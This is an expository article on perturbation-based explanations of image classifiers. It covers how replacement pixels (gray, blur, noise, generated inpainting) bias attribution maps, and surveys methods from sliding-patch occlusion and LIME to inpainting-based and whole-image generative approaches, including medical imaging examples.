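# Perturbation-based explanations of image classifiers that preserve semantic context

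## How perturbation explanations work and why replacement pixels matter

Perturbation methods explain a single prediction of an image classifier by altering the image and recording how the output changes. A region mattered to the prediction if removing it makes the output fall sharply, and probably did not if the output hardly changes. Many of these methods need no access to the classifier's internal workings, so they apply to any model that takes an image and returns a score.

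Removing part of an image means replacing its pixels with others, and the classifier responds to the replacements too. The replacement pixels can therefore change which parts of the image appear to matter, and researchers disagree about how to choose them.

### Masking a region and subtracting the scores

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each class. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people usually read them as probabilities, such as 0.90 for "husky" and 0.06 for "wolf". The classifiers in most of the experiments below choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Training adjusts a classifier until it gives high numbers to the right classes, but leaves no record of which parts of a photograph the classifier uses.

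Write s(x) for the score that the classifier gives to one class, normally the class it predicts, on the image x. To remove part of x, an investigator needs a mask m, which is 1 on the pixels to remove and 0 everywhere else, and a fill, meaning whatever replaces the removed pixels (gray, blur, noise, generated content). The altered image x' is

x' = x(1 − m) + fill·m

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the fill takes its place. The region's attribution is the score before minus the score after:

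attribution = s(x) − s(x')

A region with a positive attribution supported the prediction, and one with a negative attribution counted against it. Coloring each region of the image by its attribution gives an attribution map, a heatmap of what contributed to the prediction. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) write several well-known methods in this notation, which makes them easy to compare.

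In an invented example, a photograph shows a husky standing on snow under a pale sky, and the classifier gives "husky" a score of 0.90. Covering the dog with a gray patch lowers the score to 0.30, covering the snow lowers it to 0.70, and covering the sky lowers it to 0.85. Each region's attribution is the drop in score, which is 0.60 for the dog, 0.20 for the snow and 0.05 for the sky.

Snow and sky are part of the scene context, which is everything around the object that may influence a prediction, including the background, the setting and other objects that tend to appear with it. One of the oldest reasons for running this kind of test is to find out whether a classifier recognizes the object or relies on its surroundings.

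### From gray squares to learned masks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a gray square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the classifier predicted "pomeranian" at most positions, but the prediction changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. Researchers call this procedure sliding-patch occlusion. In Agarwal and Nguyen's version, a 29×29-pixel patch moves in steps of 3 pixels across a 224×224 image, which takes 4,356 classifier runs and produces a 66×66 map.

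Occlusion tests one patch at a time, so it misses redundancy. If the classifier can recognize a dog from either ear, hiding one ear changes nothing, and both ears look unimportant. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), hides several regions at once. It remains among the most widely used methods. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original by January 2025. For images, LIME works as follows.

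1. Cut the image into superpixels, small connected groups of similar pixels that each count as one feature.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels masked. For each copy, a string z of ones and zeros records which superpixels stayed (1) and which went (0).
3. Run the classifier on every copy and note the score.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies that resemble the original count most.
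5. Fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the classifier near this one image. It is usually linear: g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d·z_d. The fit chooses the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared gaps between g and the classifier's scores as small as possible. Each coefficient is the attribution of its superpixel.

The original version filled masked superpixels with gray and kept only a handful of superpixels in the final formula. According to *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026), the current defaults replace each masked superpixel with its mean color and fit the surrogate by ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small without forcing any to zero.

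If the effects of the three regions in the husky picture were additive, the surrogate would be 0.05 + 0.60·dog + 0.20·snow + 0.05·sky, which gives 0.90 when all three are present. Three regions allow only eight combinations of kept and replaced regions. A real image with 50 superpixels allows more than a quadrillion, of which LIME typically samples about a thousand. This is one reason its maps can change with the random seed, as Agarwal and Nguyen found.

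LIME can still help people spot a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 25 did afterwards.

The effects of regions do not always add up, though. Suppose graying out the dog and the snow together lowers the husky score to 0.25, where simple addition would predict 0.10. The snow is then worth 0.20 while the dog is visible (0.90 against 0.70) but only 0.05 once the dog is grayed out (0.30 against 0.25). Neither number is more correct. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases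 its method, SHAP, on this value. It also proves that LIME's regression produces Shapley values under one particular weighting of the altered copies, which is not the weighting LIME uses.

All these methods fix the shapes of the regions in advance. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimizer find the shape. In the notation above (theirs runs the other way, with 1 for a pixel that stays), it looks for the mask that minimizes

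λ·(total area of m) + s(x')

where m may take any value between 0 and 1 and λ sets the price of deleting. The result is the smallest deletion that destroys the prediction. They call this the deletion game. In the matching preservation game, the optimizer looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score up. The search needs the classifier's gradients, meaning how the score responds to small changes in the mask, so it asks for more access than occlusion or LIME do.

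Some of the masks were surprising. For a picture labeled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blotted out each by hand and found that removing the spoon lowered the score more. They suggest that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, and a look through some of the images seemed to support this.

An optimizer can also lower the score without removing what the network recognized. In one photograph, instead of deleting a pole, the mask introduced sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. In another, it drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi made such artifacts harder to produce by shifting the image a few pixels at random during the search, penalizing abrupt changes in the mask, and learning the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells before enlarging it. They also found that replacing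 pixels with a constant color or noise was more prone to these artifacts than blurring. They wanted deletions to look natural, but used color, noise and blur as stand-ins because they had no way to regenerate the scene.

### What the fill adds to the measurement

The difference s(x) − s(x') cannot separate the effect of removing the old pixels from the effect of adding the new ones. In the invented husky example, any gray patch might by itself lower the score by 0.15, regardless of its position, because the classifier handles gray rectangles badly.

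| Region grayed out | Score afterwards | Measured attribution | Real effect, if gray alone costs 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Snow | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sky | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

The snow looked a third as important as the dog but is really a ninth as important. The sky seemed to support "husky" but actually counts against it. The ranking stays the same here only because the penalty is the same for every patch, which there is no reason to expect in practice. If the penalty were 0.18 for the big patch over the snow and 0.02 for the small one over the sky, the real effects would be 0.02 and 0.03, and the sky would rank above the snow.

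Agarwal and Nguyen tested real classifiers by placing a gray patch of 53 by 53 pixels entirely outside the box around the object in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The score still changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when generated content filled the same places. This suggests that a good part of the 0.09 came from the gray itself rather than from the loss of the original pixels. The difference is not a clean estimate of gray's effect, though, because generated content may also restore some scene context that the classifier was using.

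Heavier masking can distort the score much more. In one of their photographs, the classifier recognized a freight car with a score of 0.832. A gray patch over part of the car lowered the score to 0.391. When LIME grayed out pieces of the background and left the car in view, the score fell to 0.003. Taken at face value, these drops attribute nearly the whole prediction to the background and about half of it to part of the car.

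More likely, the classifier no longer responded to a freight car at all. LIME made 100,000 gray-masked copies of 200 photographs, and about a fifth of the copies received one of just three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze, or hen-of-the-wood, a ruffled gray-brown mushroom. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls such systematic shifts missingness bias when they come from the masking itself and not from the loss of relevant content.

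Picking a better color does not reliably help. Lindl and colleagues tried eight fixed rules for LIME's fill, including black, the image's mean color, the mean color of neighboring superpixels, and the median color along the image border. On one photograph of a band-aid, none of the eight ranked the band-aid as the most important region. They chose that photograph because the default had failed on it, so the result shows that all eight rules can fail on the same image, but not how often this happens. They explain that a fixed color may fail because it is too close to the color it replaces, or because the superpixel's outline reveals what was inside it.

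A fill can also remove too little. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, the average score for the original class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among ImageNet's classes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which describes 26 explanation methods as forms of simulated removal, sets a strict test that a removed feature's old value must have no influence on the output. Blur fails this test because large smooth objects, such as mountains, remain visible after blurring. LIME's current default also fails, because it fills each superpixel with its mean color, which is calculated from the pixels LIME is supposed to have removed.

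A score of 0.30 can be read as a 30 percent chance only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 30 percent of the images with that score belong to the class. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that common classifiers lose calibration under the alterations that explanation methods use. A fall from 0.90 to 0.30 therefore may not reflect any real fall in the chance that the picture shows a husky.

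They also proved that a standard measure of how useful visible features are across a whole dataset equals the information that the masked predictions carry about the true label, plus a bias from the fully masked baseline, minus the calibration error. Poor calibration therefore makes useful features look less useful, and calibrating the classifier on ordinary photographs is not enough to prevent this. Their remedy rescales the classifier's confidence according to how much of the image is masked. It doesn't change the order of the classes, so a masked freight car that the classifier has labeled a jigsaw puzzle keeps that label.

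### In distribution, faithful and plausible

An image is in distribution if it resembles the classifier's training images, and out of distribution if it does not. Photographs partly covered by gray rectangles are out of distribution for nearly every classifier. Training never pushed the classifier toward any particular answer on such images, so its answers may have little to do with how it treats ordinary pictures. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) argues that a model's responses to gray patches show only how it reacts to gray patches. The paper adds that being in distribution does not make a feature meaningful. If many of the horse pictures in a training set carry a copyright tag, the tag is in distribution, although it has nothing to do with horses.

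Correlated features tend to occur together in the data, so that one predicts the other. Huskies and snow are one example, and chocolate sauce and spoons appear to be another. Such correlations make it harder to say what a natural replacement would be. If most huskies in the training photographs stand on snow, the most natural replacement for the snow under a husky is more snow.

"Plausible" has two unrelated uses in this literature, which causes a good deal of confusion. An input is plausible if the altered image could pass for a real scene, while an explanation is plausible if it agrees with the reason a person would expect. For example, a husky with a gray rectangle where its legs should be is an implausible input. A map that highlights the dog and not the snow is a plausible explanation, regardless of the fill used to produce it.

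Faithfulness differs from both uses. It is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier actually computes, whether or not it looks right. The spoon is an implausible explanation for "chocolate sauce", but it was faithful by Fong and Vedaldi's check. Other explanations are plausible but unfaithful, which is more dangerous. If a classifier relies on snow, a neat heatmap of the dog will reassure people and mislead them.

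Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local faithfulness, meaning that an explanation should match the classifier's behavior near the image being explained. Explanations based on superpixels can fail to achieve even this. For example, a classifier may label photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, which no choice of superpixels can add or remove.

### Rival answers to the hole in the image

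One approach is to use a generative model to fill the masked region with content that matches the rest of the picture. Agarwal and Nguyen, and later Lindl and colleagues, use this technique, called inpainting, so that the classifier sees something close to an ordinary photograph without the object.

Ademi and colleagues object that this still changes one region at a time. Correlated features may lie far apart in the image, and a random choice of segments will seldom include all of them. Ademi and colleagues instead use a generative model to vary the whole image, so that these features can change together, and then measure how much each segment changed.

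Jain and colleagues prefer to leave out the removed pixels rather than replace them. Vision transformers allow this because they process an image as a set of separate patches and can run with some of them missing. Older convolutional networks cannot do this because they slide their filters across a continuous grid of pixels.

The remaining answer is to accept unnatural inputs. SHAP's most common implementation draws replacement values from the data without checking that they fit the rest of the input, and Covert and colleagues point to work by Janzing and co-authors on the advantages of this approach. In the husky example, an inpainting model that puts snow back under the dog will make the snow seem irrelevant, even if the classifier depends on it heavily. Replacing the snow with something that never occurs under huskies produces an unnatural image, but it separates the dog from the snow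 and so shows which of the two the classifier uses.

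## Filling removed regions with generated content that fits the scene

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, ask which region of an image would change the classifier's output the most if plausible alternative content replaced it. They argue for generating that content by inpainting because a classifier can behave differently on unnatural images than on ordinary ones, which weakens any explanation based on unnatural images.

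An inpainting model, or inpainter, generates the replacement content. People who favor inpainting want the removed object to disappear and the altered picture to still resemble the photographs the classifier was trained on. Filling the region with gray or blurring it often achieves neither. Inpainting can fail too, because an inpainter good enough to make the picture look real may do so by putting the object back.

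### Averaging over what might have been there

Suppose a mask hides part of a photograph. Many things could plausibly have been in the hidden part, some of them more likely than others given the pixels that remain. Chang and colleagues define the score without the region as the average over all of these possibilities:

score without the region = average of s(kept, fill), with each fill drawn from p(removed | kept)

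Here p(removed | kept) is the probability of each possible fill for the removed region, given the rest of the image. Nobody can write down this distribution for photographs, so a generative model approximates it. In practice, an investigator samples a few fills from the model, runs the classifier on each completed image and averages the scores.

In the invented husky photograph from the previous section, four fills for the snow might be fresh snow, trampled snow, frosty grass and gravel, with "husky" scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.74. The average is 0.83, so the snow's attribution is 0.07, compared with 0.20 when the gray patch replaced it. Fills that are uncommon in such scenes are rarely drawn, so they have little effect on the average.

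Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, had already done this for small patches. They slid a 10 by 10 pixel window across the image and used the two-pixel border around it as context. From a normal distribution fitted to image patches, they drew 10 possible contents for the window that agreed with the border, and averaged the classifier's output over the draws. Because the windows overlap, each pixel's attribution is the average over all the windows that covered it.

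They measured the change in odds, not in probability. With odds defined as p/(1 − p), the attribution is

log₂(odds before) − log₂(odds after)

A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.30 is 4.4 on this scale. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is 3.3, so small changes remain visible when the classifier is nearly certain.

For comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues also filled the window with content from the same position in other photographs, ignoring the surroundings. The resulting maps were more diffuse, and in a picture of a saxophone they assigned too much importance to pixels that the neighboring pixels already predicted. When the fill is fitted to the surroundings, a pixel gets a high attribution only if the classifier uses it and its neighbors don't predict it. A later section covers the dispute about correlated features, which concerns whether the second condition belongs in an explanation.

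The method was slow, taking between 20 and 70 minutes per image depending on the classifier. It also took little of the surrounding scene into account. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) points out that the same patch can mean different things in different surroundings, and that a distribution conditioned on a small block leaves out everything beyond it. A two-pixel border is enough to continue a texture, but it contains almost no information about whether the removed region is in a dog or a sofa.

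### Searching for the region and filling it at the same time

Chang and colleagues widened the view to the whole image and replaced the sliding window with a search. Their method is called FIDO, for "fill in the dropout region". Fong and Vedaldi had searched for a single mask with values anywhere between 0 and 1. FIDO instead gives each pixel a probability and flips a coin, so that any particular mask either removes a pixel or leaves it alone. For the deletion game, the search runs like this:

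1. Set every pixel's probability of removal to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks from these probabilities.
3. Let the inpainter fill the holes in each copy, and run the classifier on the results.
4. Shift the probabilities toward masks that did better, and repeat for 300 batches.

The final probabilities are the attribution map. The method works on a 56 by 56 grid and enlarges the result, which keeps the search manageable and the maps smooth. One image takes about a minute on a single GPU.

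"Better" depends on which game the search is playing. For deletion, FIDO uses the same kind of formula as Fong and Vedaldi, averaged over the masks, with s now standing for the log odds of the class. For preservation, it minimizes the average of

−s(x') + λ·(area kept)

Chang and colleagues tried both deletion and preservation and chose preservation, because the deletion maps contained more artifacts. They suspect that deletion is too easy, since an ImageNet classifier has 999 other classes and a stray change that raises the score of any of them can lower the score of the right one. Raising the score of one particular class by filling in pixels is much harder.

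For a photograph that the classifier labeled "goose" with a score of 1.000, FIDO found a small region that kept the score at 0.999 when the inpainter replaced everything else. Chang and colleagues then removed parts of that region by hand. The score was 0.945 without the part on the head and 0.347 without the part on the body, so the classifier depended far more on the body. For a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, the region included some of the net around the fish, so filling removed regions with plausible content can still lead to an explanation that many people would find unconvincing.

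Chang and colleagues compared fills by removing random pixels from 1,000 images and checking how well the classifier still recognized them. Random removal should leave the subject recognizable, and the class probability stayed higher with two learned inpainters than with mean color, blur or noise. This is fair evidence that the generated pixels disturb the classifier less. But an inpainter does well on this test by restoring what was there, so the result cannot show that it is good at removing things.

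Chang and colleagues also tried using the inpainter in Fong and Vedaldi's search without the random sampling, but it worked badly. A mask value of 0.4 can blend a photograph with its blurred copy, whereas an inpainter needs each pixel to be either kept or removed. Rounding the mask values to 0 or 1 produced maps that were too spread out or too sparse, depending on the cutoff. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality of the explanations is limited by how well the generator models what belongs in the removed region.

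### Putting an inpainter inside older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen modified three existing explanation methods to fill removed regions with the output of an inpainter, DeepFill-v1. They used one version trained on ImageNet and another trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, and paired each with a classifier trained on the same dataset.

SP-G, the simplest of the three, is sliding-patch occlusion with generated content. At each position, the inpainter fills the square patch based on the rest of the image. In one photograph of a nail, a gray patch lowered the "nail" score even when it was well away from the nail. With generated content, the score held fairly steady until the patch reached the nail. SP-G calls the inpainter once per position, so at the 0.2 seconds per fill that Agarwal and Nguyen report, 4,356 positions would take almost 15 minutes.

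LIME-G keeps LIME's procedure, but the inpainter fills all the hidden superpixels of a copy together, so the content that replaces a given superpixel varies from copy to copy. The inpainter can continue the object across the gap if the superpixel's neighbors are visible, but it may fill the whole area with background if they are hidden too. This helps when an object covers two superpixels and disappears only when both are hidden. However, a surrogate that gives each superpixel one fixed coefficient cannot represent this joint effect.

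Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask needed more changes, because Agarwal and Nguyen found in early trials that adding an inpainter to the original search did not improve its maps. The search was unstable, and they thought its penalties on area and roughness outweighed any effect of the generated content. They wrote a simpler version, MP2, which starts with an empty mask of 28 by 28 cells and in each round adds the two cells where the classifier's gradient is largest. It stops when the class score reaches chance, which is 0.001 for ImageNet. MP2-G inpaints the masked area instead of blurring it as MP2 does, which is possible because each cell is now either in the mask or out of it.

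All three versions use only one fill per mask, so they lose the average over plausible contents that made the approach attractive in theory.

MP2-G uses the deletion game. Agarwal and Nguyen disagree here with Chang and colleagues, who had used the same inpainter, DeepFill, for preservation. To see which task suited DeepFill, Agarwal and Nguyen used a segmentation network to outline the birds in 50 photographs. When DeepFill replaced the bird, the results looked like real scenes without a bird. When it replaced the background instead, feathers and beaks appeared in the surroundings, because DeepFill had learned to fill a gap from what lies around it and only the bird was left.

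Chang and colleagues worry that a search for the smallest deletion will exploit artifacts, while Agarwal and Nguyen worry that the inpainter cannot produce the images that preservation requires. MP2-G did better than FIDO on the accuracy benchmarks that Agarwal and Nguyen ran, but the two methods also search differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of choosing deletion or preservation.

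Newer generators also have trouble filling large holes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test that uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to fill the removed pixels with content from the classifier's second-choice class. The test removes at most half of the image, because beyond that point Stable Diffusion often just adds another object of the second class.

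### Whether the object is really gone

Agarwal and Nguyen next measured how much of an object remains after each fill. They outlined the birds in 1,000 photographs, replaced them in four ways, and ran Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on the results. They also computed LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing their features inside a neural network. Larger values mean a bigger difference from the original photograph.

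| What replaced the bird | Images still classified correctly | LPIPS distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% | 0 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 2.42 |
| Gray | 13.3% | 3.19 |
| Generated content | 8.9% | 3.21 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 3.64 |

Blurring a bird preserves its rough shape and color, and the classifier still named the species in a quarter of the blurred pictures. Graying out the bird also leaves its outline. Inpainting replaces the bird with generated content and removes the outline too, and the classifier labeled only 8.9 percent of those pictures correctly. Agarwal and Nguyen write that blurred or grayed-out objects remain three times as recognizable as inpainted ones. That is right for blur, but the ratio for gray is 1.5.

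Noise did best on this test, so removal alone can't justify inpainting. The case for inpainting has to be that it removes nearly as much and leaves an image the classifier can still handle normally. A classifier may fail on the noisy pictures because the bird is gone or because a bird-shaped area of static interferes with the rest of the image, and the 4.4 percent figure doesn't distinguish between these causes.

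The remaining 8.9 percent, about 90 times the chance rate for 1,000 classes, is also ambiguous. Some of it may come from backgrounds that suggest a species, in which case the classifier is using scene context and a good explanation should reveal that. Some may come from parts of the bird that the segmentation network missed or the inpainter extended.

LIME's gray copies are better evidence that gray disturbs the whole image. The classifier gave a fifth of them one of just three labels, whereas three labels would account for 0.3 percent of the copies if they were spread evenly over ImageNet's classes. When Agarwal and Nguyen inpainted the hidden superpixels instead, the labels were spread almost evenly across the classes. Half of the 200 photographs used to make these copies were cases where LIME-G had given steadier maps than LIME, and half were cases where it had not, so the sample was not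 random. However, a difference this large is unlikely to depend on how the photographs were chosen.

For example, one of their photographs shows a kuvasz, a large white dog. The classifier labeled four of five copies with grayed-out superpixels "paper towel". The dog's score was close to zero whichever superpixels were missing, so the surrogate model had almost no variation to fit, and the attribution map changed with each random seed. The inpainted copies mostly kept a high score but lost it when the dog's eye was missing, so LIME-G put the attribution on the eye every time.

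Inpainting sometimes caused the opposite problem. In examples where LIME's maps were steadier than LIME-G's, the inpainted copies kept high scores whatever the mask had covered, because too much of the evidence remained in the image or the inpainting restored it. The surrogate again had little variation to fit.

### Leftover edges and a better inpainter

Lindl and colleagues found out how a removed object can reappear when the region is filled in. Their method, LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), is LIME with a newer inpainter, LaMa. Each of LaMa's layers combines a local view of the image with a global one based on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves that span its full width. This lets the network use distant parts of the image when it fills a large hole.

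In one photograph, a mask covered three rose hips, the red fruits of a rose, and LaMa painted three rose hips back in. The superpixels had not followed the fruit exactly, so thin slivers of red remained around the edge of the hole, and LaMa reconstructed the rest from them. An inpainter that makes better use of such traces is also more likely to restore what the mask was meant to remove.

To fix this, Lindl and colleagues enlarge each superpixel once, before sampling starts. They trace its outline and add every pixel within a square extending m pixels out from each point on the outline. The mask for an altered copy is then the union of the enlarged superpixels that are switched off. With m set to 8, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. On the band-aid photograph where all eight fixed-color rules had failed, LILI ranked the band-aid first.

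Enlarged superpixels overlap their neighbors, so switching one off also removes a strip of its neighbors. The surrogate model then attributes some of the neighbors' effect to that superpixel. Lindl and colleagues acknowledge that m needs tuning, and suspect that the overlap is one reason LILI's maps vary more between runs than LIME's.

To check realism, they computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. Inception-v3 turns every image into 2,048 numbers just before its final layer. If the real images have mean μ and covariance Σ in these numbers, and the altered images have mean μ' and covariance Σ', then

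FID = ‖μ − μ'‖² + trace(Σ + Σ' − 2(ΣΣ')^½)

A low value means the network represents the two sets similarly. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 altered copies, five per photograph. They also timed the three methods on 100 images, with m between 0 and 8 for the two that inpaint.

| Method | What replaces a hidden superpixel | FID | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
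| LIME | Its mean color | 30.5 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | Content from DeepFill | 56.5 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| LILI | Content from LaMa | 6.7 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

The copies filled by LaMa are much closer to real photographs than the others. Surprisingly, DeepFill's copies are less natural by this measure than those filled with flat color. Whether inpainting keeps images in distribution therefore depends on the inpainter and the holes.

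There are a few likely reasons for this result. LIME hides superpixels at random, which can leave large, ragged gaps across the picture and give a weak inpainter little surrounding image to work from. Filling each superpixel with its own average color also turns the photograph into a coarse mosaic, which may stay fairly close to the original in Inception's features. Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME filled regions with plain gray instead, so their finding that DeepFill gave a better spread of labels does not contradict this one. Lindl and colleagues also used a later reimplementation of DeepFill, not the original code.

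A low FID does not show that a fill has removed the hidden object. An inpainter that rebuilt every hidden object perfectly would score close to zero but be useless for explanation, because nothing would have been removed. As evidence of removal, Lindl and colleagues show that confidence falls on individual pictures such as the rose hips, but they report no test comparable to the one on 1,000 birds.

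LaMa was a compromise between realism and computing time. Diffusion models produce more convincing images but take far longer to generate each one, and LIME needs about a thousand altered copies per explanation. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model on drone photographs of seals, but it edits chosen objects and backgrounds instead of sampling a thousand random masks.

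### Replacing diseased tissue with healthy tissue

Sometimes the most natural fill is what the classifier relies on. For example, a classifier may identify a husky by the snow around it. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an inpainter will replace the dog with snow, which gives such a classifier more of the evidence it uses. The paper concludes that a fill should not depend on the image, at least for comparing explanation methods.

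This problem can be partly avoided in medical images, where the investigator can decide in advance what should fill the removed region. A doctor who asks why a classifier flagged a scan wants to know what the classifier would have done if the suspicious tissue had been healthy. An inpainter trained only on healthy scans suits this question because it has not learned to generate tumors.

Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, filled removed regions of mammograms with generated healthy-looking tissue. They first trained a classifier to separate scans with a mass from healthy ones, using 1,231 scans with masses and 2,000 without. They then trained an inpainter on the healthy scans alone, cutting up to 400 small holes in each for it to fill. The explanation for a prediction is a small, smooth region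 that, once filled by the inpainter, changes the classifier's prediction. An optimizer searches for this region by adjusting a mask over 100 steps.

Before relying on the maps, they checked the inpainter. Replacing healthy tissue with generated healthy tissue should not affect the classifier's performance, but replacing a mass should reduce it. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random scan with a mass scores higher than a random healthy one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.89 on the unaltered test scans, 0.88 after they inpainted healthy tissue, and 0.83 after they inpainted masses.

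The first half of this check is convincing, because a fill that disturbed the classifier by itself would also have lowered the score when applied to healthy tissue, and the score there hardly fell. Major and colleagues also take the fall to 0.83 as a sign that the inpainter works properly, but the fall is small, leaving about 85 percent of the AUC's margin over chance. If the classifier had relied on the masses alone and the inpainter had erased them completely, the AUC should have dropped most of the way to 0.5. Parts of the masses may have been outside the filled regions, or the classifier may have been using signs elsewhere in the breast.

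The resulting maps covered about 2 percent of the breast on average and tended to follow the edges of the masses. Major and colleagues find this reasonable because the edge distinguishes a mass from its surroundings. This makes the maps plausible as explanations, but they are not necessarily faithful to how the classifier reached its decision.

*Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same group, replaces the slow search with a second network trained to output the mask directly. The inpainter is needed only during training, after which the network produces 75 mammogram maps per second. The group also tried the approach on chest X-rays for tuberculosis. In their version of the mammogram check, inpainting the masses lowered the AUC only from 0.89 to 0.86.

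More recent medical work uses diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A procedure called RePaint uses such a model for inpainting. At each step, it adds that step's level of noise to the known part of the scan and combines it with the part the model is generating. The model then removes noise from both parts together. Because the parts can still clash at the seams, RePaint repeatedly adds some noise back and removes it again, which gives the model more chances to fit the new tissue to its surroundings.

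Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, applied RePaint to microscope images of lymph nodes, using a diffusion model trained on normal tissue. Replacing the area that a heatmap marked as most important gave an LPIPS distance of 0.038 from the original image, compared with 0.070 for blurring the area and 0.111 for blackening it. They counted the low distance as success because the altered image had stayed close to real tissue. Agarwal and Nguyen had instead counted a high LPIPS distance as success because it meant that the bird had gone. Both readings make sense, but a low distance could mean either a realistic removal or no removal at all.

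Afshar and colleagues warn that the procedure requires a lot of computation and that the generated tissue may miss fine detail. Garcia et al. (2026) have since used RePaint on a public collection of 20,000 mammograms in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*. To limit the computation, they shrink the scans to 512 by 512 pixels, generate the healthy versions, and enlarge them back to the original size. Enlarging cannot restore the detail that shrinking removed, so a classifier might respond to the loss of sharpness as well as to the loss of the lesion.

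A fill that looks right can still cause a medical model to make errors. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025), a generative model inpainted X-rays of children's hands, and other models then estimated age and sex from the inpainted images. Even after a correction for the average shift, the age estimates were off by 19.55 months on average, and the sex model wrongly labeled 85 X-rays of girls as male. The researchers made three inpainted versions of each patient's image, and for 29.5 percent of patients the predicted sex differed among them. An explanation based on a single version would have depended on which one the generator happened to produce. Averaging over several fills is meant to even out this variation.

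## Changing the whole image so that related features change together

Inpainting replaces one region and leaves every other pixel unchanged. This works badly when the evidence for a class is spread over several places. Blond hair, for example, may be visible above the forehead, beside each ear and on the shoulders, and random masks seldom hide all these places at once, as Ademi and colleagues point out.

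A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the hair covers 10 superpixels and LIME hides each superpixel with a probability of one half. On average, all 10 are hidden in one of every 1,024 copies, so 800 copies will probably include at most one such case. Hiding three quarters of the superpixels raises the chance to about 6 percent, but it also hides most of the face.

A generative model can instead change the whole image, because it has learned which features occur together. Some methods randomly sample many similar images and measure what changed in each. Others guide the model toward a single image that the classifier assigns to a different class.

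### Drawing similar images at random

POMELO, the method that Ademi and colleagues propose, keeps LIME's linear surrogate but fits it to newly generated images instead of masked copies. One version uses a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible functions that turns an image into a list of numbers called its latent code. Training adjusts the functions until the codes of real images follow a normal distribution, and running the chain backward turns any code into an image. To produce a variation on a photograph with code z, POMELO draws a random code z* and decodes the mixture

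(1 − λ)·z + λ·z*

For each number in the code, it draws a separate λ from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, so on average the new code is halfway between the original code and that of a random image.

The other version uses a diffusion model. It adds noise to the photograph in a way the model could undo almost exactly, then removes the noise over 50 steps while adding a little new randomness. The result resembles the original but can differ from it anywhere in the picture.

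LIME records each superpixel as present or absent, which makes no sense when every superpixel has changed a little. POMELO instead gives superpixel i a number between 0 and 1:

r_i = 1 − (difference between its old and new pixels) / (largest possible difference)

The difference is the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values. For an unchanged superpixel, r_i is 1. If every pixel in a superpixel falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so r_i is 0.75. The regression then works as in LIME, with these numbers in place of the ones and zeros.

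This number measures how much the pixels changed, regardless of what they now show. A change of lighting can lower it across the whole face without changing the hair color, so the regression needs many samples to separate the changes that matter from the rest.

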